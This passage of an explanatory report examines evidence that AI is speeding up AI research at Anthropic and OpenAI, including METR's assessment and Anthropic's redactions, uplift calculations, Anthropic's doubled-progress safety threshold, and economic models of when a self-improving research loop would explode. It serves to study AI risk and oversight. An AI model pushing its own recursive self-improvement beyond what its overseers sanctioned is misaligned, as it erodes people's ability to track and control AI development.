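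This is a serious alternative, partly because it would also explain why the estimate drops when other developers' models are included. OpenAI's speed-up would already be part of the earlier trend, so the later change would be smaller. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but better use of the same compute could still have caused it. However, Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, months before its trend changed, so this explanation works only if the large gains came well after the method was introduced.

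Most of the tasks behind AECI also have clear answers, and recent training methods work best on tasks of that kind. AECI could therefore have begun rising twice as fast while the abilities that research most lacks improved more slowly.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence on how much AI contributed and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

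The 80 per cent figure is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If progress used to run at a rate of 1 and now runs at 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is about 0.7. On this simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. With the estimate of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, so even the lower result is at the top of Greenblatt's range.

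Hiring is the most obvious explanation for the speedup other than AI. By dprkay's count, one of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted called it the biggest factor, and another called it one of the two biggest. Anthropic redacted a third researcher's preferred explanation, disclosing only that it was something other than AI.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon. The acceleration so far therefore seems to come mostly from people working faster with AI, which is some distance from full recursive self-improvement.

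### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

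According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can examine the AECI trend and try other ways of fitting it, as dprkay did, but they cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure or see how METR ruled out training compute as the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is missing too. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

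Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. Both points are reasonable. If METR had seen a method that made research much faster, publishing it would have helped competitors go faster too. But the redactions also mean that the public gets the strongest evidence on a question of wide public importance only as one organisation's judgement.

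### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted material, calculated how much more in three steps. In the same post, Cotra forecasts superintelligence within a year by extrapolating from compounding acceleration, but the calculation does not depend on that forecast.

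The first step separates better algorithms from more chips. Because effective compute is the product of the two, its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Let s be the share of earlier growth that came from algorithms, and let m be the factor by which overall progress has sped up. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve faster by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)/s

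If the pace of progress has doubled (m = 2) and algorithms used to supply half the growth, they now have to improve three times as fast. If they supplied two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. The wider range seems right, because using METR's 1.9 for m and attributing 80 per cent of the increase to AI gives a factor of 2.1 to 2.4.

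The second step asks how much labour this takes. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes a simple relationship that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

algorithmic progress = (labour)^w × (experiment compute)^(1 − w)

Here w is the weight of labour. Cotra treats labour and experiment compute as similarly important, so w is one half. If AI does not change the supply of experiment compute, labour has to grow by the square of the factor by which algorithmic progress increases, so two to three times the progress requires four to nine times the labour.

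This step is sensitive to the weight. If compute matters more, w is smaller and the labour required rises steeply:

| Weight of labour (w) | Labour needed for 2 times the algorithmic progress | For 2.5 times | For 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.2 times | 4.6 times | 6.2 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 9.9 times | 15.6 times |
| 0.33 | 8 times | 15.6 times | 27 times |

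The first step can also give compute more weight. If algorithms supplied only a third of earlier growth, they would have to improve four times as fast to double overall progress, which takes 16 times the labour if labour and compute have equal weights. When the required figure becomes implausible, the more natural conclusion is that AI did not cause the whole acceleration. The Cobb-Douglas form also lets extra labour make up for missing compute without limit. If an experiment needs a minimum amount of compute, even unlimited labour might not be enough.

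In the third step, Cotra accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in the workforce and in compute made up for this. Once algorithms improve faster, researchers use up the easy ideas faster, so the effective workforce has to grow faster to hold the new pace. Since human hiring continues at about its old rate, the uplift from AI has to keep rising. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the necessary labour uplift would be perhaps tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

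### Estimates from code and from staff

Cotra was surprised by how closely ten matched the uplift of about twelve that Anthropic staff reported. But the staff figure comes from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, where people voted with emoji. Brinsa gives twelve as the average answer, while EconoTimes gives it as the high end. METR gave the polls little weight either way, because people had not thought much about their answers.

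In a review of Anthropic's risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) had already judged that a more formal survey of the company's staff gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The agreement between ten and twelve is therefore only mildly reassuring, since both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

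Thomas Kwa of METR instead started from a measurable quantity, the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge per day. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend about half their time coding and that AI had not helped with the other half. A Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights then gives an overall uplift of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

The uplift stays close to 2.8 over a wide range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other research work, because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much of it, which frees time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers must have moved most of their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the increase.

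The result depends on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing eight by a middle value of 1.8 lowers the uplift to about 2.1. If half of the remaining code also has little value, the uplift falls to about 1.5. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR thought he was relying too heavily on one measure. The assumption that AI helps only with coding biases the estimate downward, since researchers also use AI to analyse results and look for ideas.

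An uplift of 2.8 implies a much smaller acceleration than METR's estimate. Working backwards through Cotra's first two steps gives algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Both estimates could still be right, because Kwa's covers April to June and METR's describes October, after stronger models had arrived. Anthropic's later figure of more than 45 times as much code would give an uplift of nearly seven by the same method, but by then much of the extra code is probably code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

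### OpenAI's pre-training record

A second line of evidence is OpenAI's record of pre-training loss since GPT-3.5, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. Repeating this for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, gives

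loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. At one quarter, the loss would be 1.39.

OpenAI measured 13 models on the same sample of its own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigns to the right token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and by about 17 per cent a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports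 that the speed-up is between about four and ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

The ratio is so large partly because the earlier trend was almost flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that time, but nearly all the gain came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

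The record may show OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way, and that date is close to the bend in METR's chart. gw says this should be the default explanation until there is evidence against it. Anthropic's loss, published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Techkoll reports METR's view that this is partly because Anthropic's loss never levelled off beforehand. A catch-up at OpenAI would produce this difference, though AI may have helped OpenAI catch up.

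Other explanations concern the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the record corrects for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. The sample consists of code, so training on a larger share of code could also lower the loss without making a model better at much else. OpenAI's chart plots the loss against time, and until the company also publishes the training compute for each model, outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

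The capabilities indexes show no matching change in trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. METR hypothesised on 5 December that this is because models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss. Techkoll reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly found that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability but almost no change in loss. If METR's hypothesis is right, the loss record shows that one important part of AI development has sped up, but it cannot confirm METR's estimate that overall progress at Anthropic has doubled.

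### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets a threshold with two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automation rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

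In April 2026 Anthropic still considered itself well short of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR also had access to a private version, which was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was probably lower, but considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

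In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate but gave readers little idea how close that estimate was to the threshold.

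In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought that the company had already met it. Whether it has depends partly on the comparison period. METR compares current progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference, so a doubling by METR's measure might not count as a doubling under the policy.

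On 10 November, in an amended version of the filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected, not on what it had observed from its existing models. The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. Anthropic must therefore treat the acceleration as real under its own rules, but the announcement adds little to METR's evidence that a doubling has already happened.

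## When the feedback loop would accelerate by itself

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace could now stay at its new level, fall back or keep rising. In economists' standard model, a growing AI workforce speeds up progress while ideas that get harder to find slow it down, and the main result depends on a single number, r. Most published estimates put r somewhat above 1, which would mean that a fully automated loop speeds up, but the data are weak and the margins of error usually include values below 1.

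### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model's central equation in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Chan, Winter and colleagues apply it to AI software in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. Developers can measure it by how little computation they need for a given result, so A doubles when that computation falls by half. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. E is the effective amount of research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for how much each gets done.

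The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the labour makes research only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly good ideas run out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and can't make again: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development show the same pattern, where it has taken more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate.

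The effect of β is easiest to see in the growth rate, which is the speed divided by A:

growth rate = A^(−β) × E^λ

If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. To keep the growth rate steady, a company has to keep adding labour, and each doubling of labour allows λ/β doublings of software quality. This ratio of the two exponents is the returns to research effort, r.

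So far, the extra labour has come from outside, through hiring. Now suppose that AI systems can do all of the research and that the stock of chips is fixed. If a developer halves the computation that an AI researcher needs to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Labour is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equations gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

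growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, so the condition for a loop that accelerates by itself is

r = λ/β > 1

If r is 1.5, doubling the AI workforce leads to one and a half doublings of software quality. Those increase the workforce by one and a half doublings, so each round is bigger than the last. If r is 0.5, each round is half the size of the one before. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate.

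Below, r always means the ratio λ/β. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they can be far apart. For example, if λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

The constant k also matters because it sets the initial size of the AI workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate at least millions of AI researchers. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times smaller or larger.

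### A loop that speeds up and a loop that fades

Chan, Winter and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The two values are averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, published in their 2025 Epoch AI essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

The difference λ − β is 0.39, so the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, each time software quality doubles. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. For the first doubling the example uses 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double the efficiency of training. The growth rate has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine gives a total time of

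4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, the amount of progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

A modest change in the exponents reverses the result. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1.0, r is 0.8 and λ − β is −0.2. Each doubling then takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before.

| Doubling of software quality | r = 1.39 (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | r = 1 | r = 0.8 (λ = 0.8, β = 1.0) |
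|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Sixth | 1.2 months | 4.5 months | 9.0 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 41 months | 75 months |

Automation still matters when r is below 1, even though the acceleration cannot sustain itself. In the fading loop, nine doublings take a little over six years and make the software 512 times better. With the same β and a human workforce that never grew, they would take more than 190 years, because each doubling would take twice as long as the last.

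The value of r also does not determine the size of the first jump in speed. If millions of AI researchers joined a few thousand human ones, research would presumably speed up at once, whatever happened afterwards. The 17-month calculation leaves out this jump and starts from today's pace, which makes it conservative. However, today's pace depends on companies buying more chips every year, and the calculation assumes that pace would continue without those purchases.

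The figure of 17 months also depends on a value of λ that is hard to believe. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, which means that doubling the number at most doubles the pace. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that values above 1 are unrealistic and explain that they have too little data to estimate each exponent separately, though they hope that the ratio is more reliable.

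The ratio r determines whether the loop accelerates, and the difference between the exponents determines how fast. With r at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. The example therefore supports the claim that a loop with r well above 1 would become very fast within a few years more strongly than it supports any particular date.

### How researchers estimate r

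For each field, Ho and Whitfill took the rate of software improvement from existing studies of how quickly the computation needed for a given result had fallen. They measured the amount of research by counting published papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work. They fitted the growth model to these figures with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values as well as a central estimate.

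The central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. For language models the estimate is 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, so the loop could fade quickly, explode, or do anything in between. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

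Other researchers have reached similarly uncertain results. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4. An earlier study of computer chess estimated r at 0.83, with a range from 0.53 to 1.12. Chess programs have had ratings for decades, so researchers can follow their progress year by year instead of relying on one average growth rate. The field with the best data gives the lowest value, which slightly weakens the case for an explosion, although a single board game may be a poor guide to AI research as a whole.

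All these estimates could be biased in either direction. The most serious risk of overestimating r comes from compute. Companies added chips as well as researchers during the years these studies cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from the chips. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, also bring much larger gains when a developer trains with a lot of compute than with little. If the stock of chips stopped growing, which is the assumption behind the software loop, researchers might find fewer improvements of this kind, and r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

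Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at an AI company and labour for one-third. If labour can partly make up for missing compute, in the Cobb-Douglas way that Cotra assumed, an AI workforce that grows while the chips stay fixed has only a third of the effect. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the central estimates for all three fields fall below 1. How well labour can replace compute is unsettled. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from two versions of the same analysis.

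Counting papers can also leave out relevant research. Language models use a technique called residual connections, which owes much to work in computer vision, but a count of papers on language would miss that work. The effect on r depends on how fast the missing research grew. If it grew more slowly than the research counted, total effort also grew more slowly than the researchers assumed. Each doubling of effort then achieved more than they estimated, so the true r is higher. Ho and Whitfill think this is possible, because universities have probably expanded their research more slowly than AI companies have.

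They also tried a method that does not use papers. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85, while the efficiency of training language models improved at about 1.1. With compute weighted at two-thirds and staff at one-third, the research input grew at about 1.15 a year, so r is roughly 0.96 before any correction for a fixed stock of chips. This method leaves out what OpenAI learned from researchers elsewhere, which again might make r too low.

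Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training, such as better reinforcement learning or better tools for agents, and including them would probably raise r.

Finally, the model may not apply to such fast growth. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but a software loop could multiply the research workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it predicts that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress instantly. As Ho and Whitfill point out, even infinitely many copies of the best AI researcher could not do that in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

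On this evidence, an r above 1 is plausible, and it is the central estimate for language models. But the correction for compute alone could reverse that conclusion. Ho and Whitfill think more analysis of historical data will not settle the matter. They propose experiments instead, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group discovers.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

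In the example with r = 1.39, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would take only 19 months. After 17.1 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and after 18.8 months it is a hundred times as fast. At 19 months the equation gives an infinite value for A, which mathematicians call a singularity.

Nobody in this debate seems to expect infinitely good software. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches physical limits. But a forecast that goes to infinity needs a better explanation of where it stops being accurate, and Ord provides part of one.

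Ord's first result is that growth can be faster than exponential at every stage and never reach infinity. In the standard model this is impossible, because any r above 1 leads to a singularity. But that is a consequence of writing the speed as a power of A. Consider instead

dA/dt = A × log A

If A grows at a speed of A × log A, its growth rate is log A. That rate keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but A remains finite at every date because the time it needs to climb through successive levels adds up without limit. At a speed of A^1.39, A passes through the higher levels so quickly that the total time is finite. Growth at A × log A could occur if each AI researcher learned a little from all the others, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number.

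This would be a curiosity if feedback were instantaneous, because few equations fall in the gap between exponential growth and a singularity. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord therefore treats the loop as a series of separate steps. Tₙ is the generation time of the nth trip round the loop, and the gain ΔAₙ is how much that trip adds to A. Ord then proves that A reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

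T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

A singularity requires that the generation times have a finite total and that the gains do not. If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of trips can be complete by any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise above its starting value plus that total, however many trips there are. The two conditions together are also sufficient, because the endless series of trips is then complete by a finite date, and A passes every finite level before that date.

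A fixed generation time therefore makes a singularity impossible, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. Suppose, in the example with r = 1.39, that each generation takes 4.5 months and its improvements feed into the research only when it is complete. If the first generation doubles software quality, quality reaches about 48 times its starting level after four generations, or 18 months. With instant feedback, the same equation gives about 1,900 times the starting level after 18 months and infinity a month later. The loop is still very fast with the delay. After 27 months, software quality is about 2,600 times its starting level, and each generation improves on the last by a larger factor than before.

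The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the opposite case in 1985. Suppose that AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and that they run on those computers. Each doubling of computing speed then takes half as long as the last, and if the first takes two years, the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Computing speed also grows without limit, so both of Ord's conditions hold.

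A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that all the trips together take a finite time. If the trips take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity. If the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is a very slightly faster decline, the total is finite. The size of the gains matters surprisingly little by comparison. With the slower decline, A would not reach infinity in finite time even if it multiplied by 2^A on every trip. With the faster one, it would do so even if it grew by only 1 on the first trip, a half on the second, a third on the third and so on.

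Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get close to zero. Some loops can take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software through which it uses its tools. But this changes only a small part of what makes the system good at research, so the gains would soon run out. Designing a better way to pre-train a model, by contrast, takes months.

If there is a minimum generation time, Ord expects an explosion to go through phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. In the second phase, the generation time falls as AI takes over, and progress becomes faster than exponential. In the third phase, the generation time has reached its minimum, and progress may become exponential again at a much higher rate, until software quality levels off near an upper limit. The standard model could describe the second phase well but be wrong about the third.

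This also limits what anyone can learn from a measured acceleration such as METR's. Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on how the loop behaves over its whole future, which a few months of measurement can't show. A capability measure that grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after would be growing faster than exponentially, but continuing the pattern would not lead to a singularity. Nobody can tell from doubling times either, since they can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

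The difference between a singularity and very fast growth may not matter much for most practical purposes. As Ord points out, if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never increased again, companies would still make a decade of progress every year.

### More researchers or better ones

The standard model of an intelligence explosion mostly describes a growing number of AI researchers whose ability stays the same. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and thinks it may be a lower limit on what could happen, since developers could also use the labour to make AI more intelligent.

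Chan, Winter and colleagues also apply the equation to improvements in ability. If a new training method makes a model more capable without reducing the compute needed to run it, the number of AI researchers stays the same. To keep E proportional to A, they have to assume that a model trained with twice the effective compute does the work of twice as many researchers, which they describe as questionable.

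The estimate of r could be too low or too high. A very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a brilliant one, in which case greater ability matters more than the model assumes and the true r is higher. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. But Ho and Whitfill add that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. If research effort increases intelligence more slowly than it increases efficiency, r could be lower.

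There is no agreed scale for measuring this. The standard ratings of chess programs have risen in a roughly straight line, but the same improvement looks exponential when expressed as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Two METR researchers encountered a related gap in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, written with seven other economists. In a July note on that work (METR, 2026), they identify the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the loop, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

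Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, tries to repair the model by separating two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the research still has to wait for people to do the rest. Improving capability alone spreads the same number of AI researchers over more and more tasks.

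This gives two versions of r, and both have to be above 1. Using growth rates per year, Tadepalli's central figures are

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 0.86 in both lines is the growth of research staff at AI companies, and 0.92 is the growth of efficiency. In the second line, 1.93 is the growth of METR's time horizons since 2023, and 0.46 is the share of that growth due to software instead of compute. The 1.31 describes how much research work consists of long tasks. At that value, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The 0.61 measures how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another.

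The efficiency figure is so close to 1 that small differences in the data change the result. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible input values, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Capability alone was sufficient in another 37 per cent, efficiency alone in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the combinations.

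Better data on efficiency would therefore help most. Tadepalli calculates that knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the loop explodes, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent. The most direct measurement tracks the fall in the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of better hardware, this gives an efficiency growth rate of 1.17 a year, which would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.36. But the measurement covers only a few models with published weights over a short period, so Tadepalli combined it with three estimates based on training to get a rate of 0.92 a year.

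The capability figure is less reliable than it looks. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, and it assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. OpenAI's agents often fail at short tasks and sometimes succeed at long ones, so the time horizon may be a poor guide to how much work still needs people. The estimated split of research work between short and long tasks also comes from 96 tasks that METR selected for testing AI, which may not resemble the mix of work at an AI company.

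Tadepalli's model improves on the standard version by not assuming that AI has already taken over all of the research. People always keep some of the tasks, and the loop can still accelerate if their share shrinks quickly enough. But if an AI system could choose research directions better than any person, the model would count it only as a more efficient worker, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also includes the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute needed for their experiments.

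## What could slow the loop

The equation behind r assumes that AI researchers can always put their labour to use. But they would also need chips for experiments, data for new models to learn from, people for tasks AI can't do, and time for training runs to finish. Chips probably matter most, because extra AI researchers are of little use if more labour can't replace experiments. The evidence on whether labour can replace them is thin and contradictory. The other limits look more likely to slow a software loop, or confine it to some fields, than to stop it.

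### Compute for experiments

Suppose a company has enough chips for ten large experiments a week, and its AI workforce grows a hundredfold. The new researchers can't run more large experiments, but they can choose the ten more carefully, catch mistakes before the runs start and replace some large experiments with small ones. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. A standard formula for research output F is

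F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is compute for experiments, L is labour and γ is the weight of compute. With equal weights and a fixed stock of chips, extra labour multiplies research output as follows:

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
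| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, so the supply of chips caps research no matter how many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu calculate that if σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1 for an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by the weight of labour, which is 3 if labour counts for a third. If σ is below 1, the loop can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

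Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from companies' spending. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if the two are good substitutes, companies should have bought far more compute per employee. They found this pattern in 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

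Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation became cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the top row of the table. Better algorithms would not relax this limit, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for the largest runs by the same factor.

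The answer therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, and neither estimate is reliable enough to settle that. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the data cannot show whether companies changed it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 R&D compute for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, compared with the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed, though the definitions may differ.

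The main reply is that small experiments can often predict large ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small scales and might learn to do it better, although small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier. If an experiment a thousandth of the size gave the same answer, a company could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the condition for an explosion. Extrapolation would have to keep improving to change it.

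The *TasteVal* results give some reason to think that choosing experiments better could reduce the compute AI research needs, since models were quickly becoming more efficient with experimental compute. But even a model that chose experiments perfectly would still need compute to run some of them.

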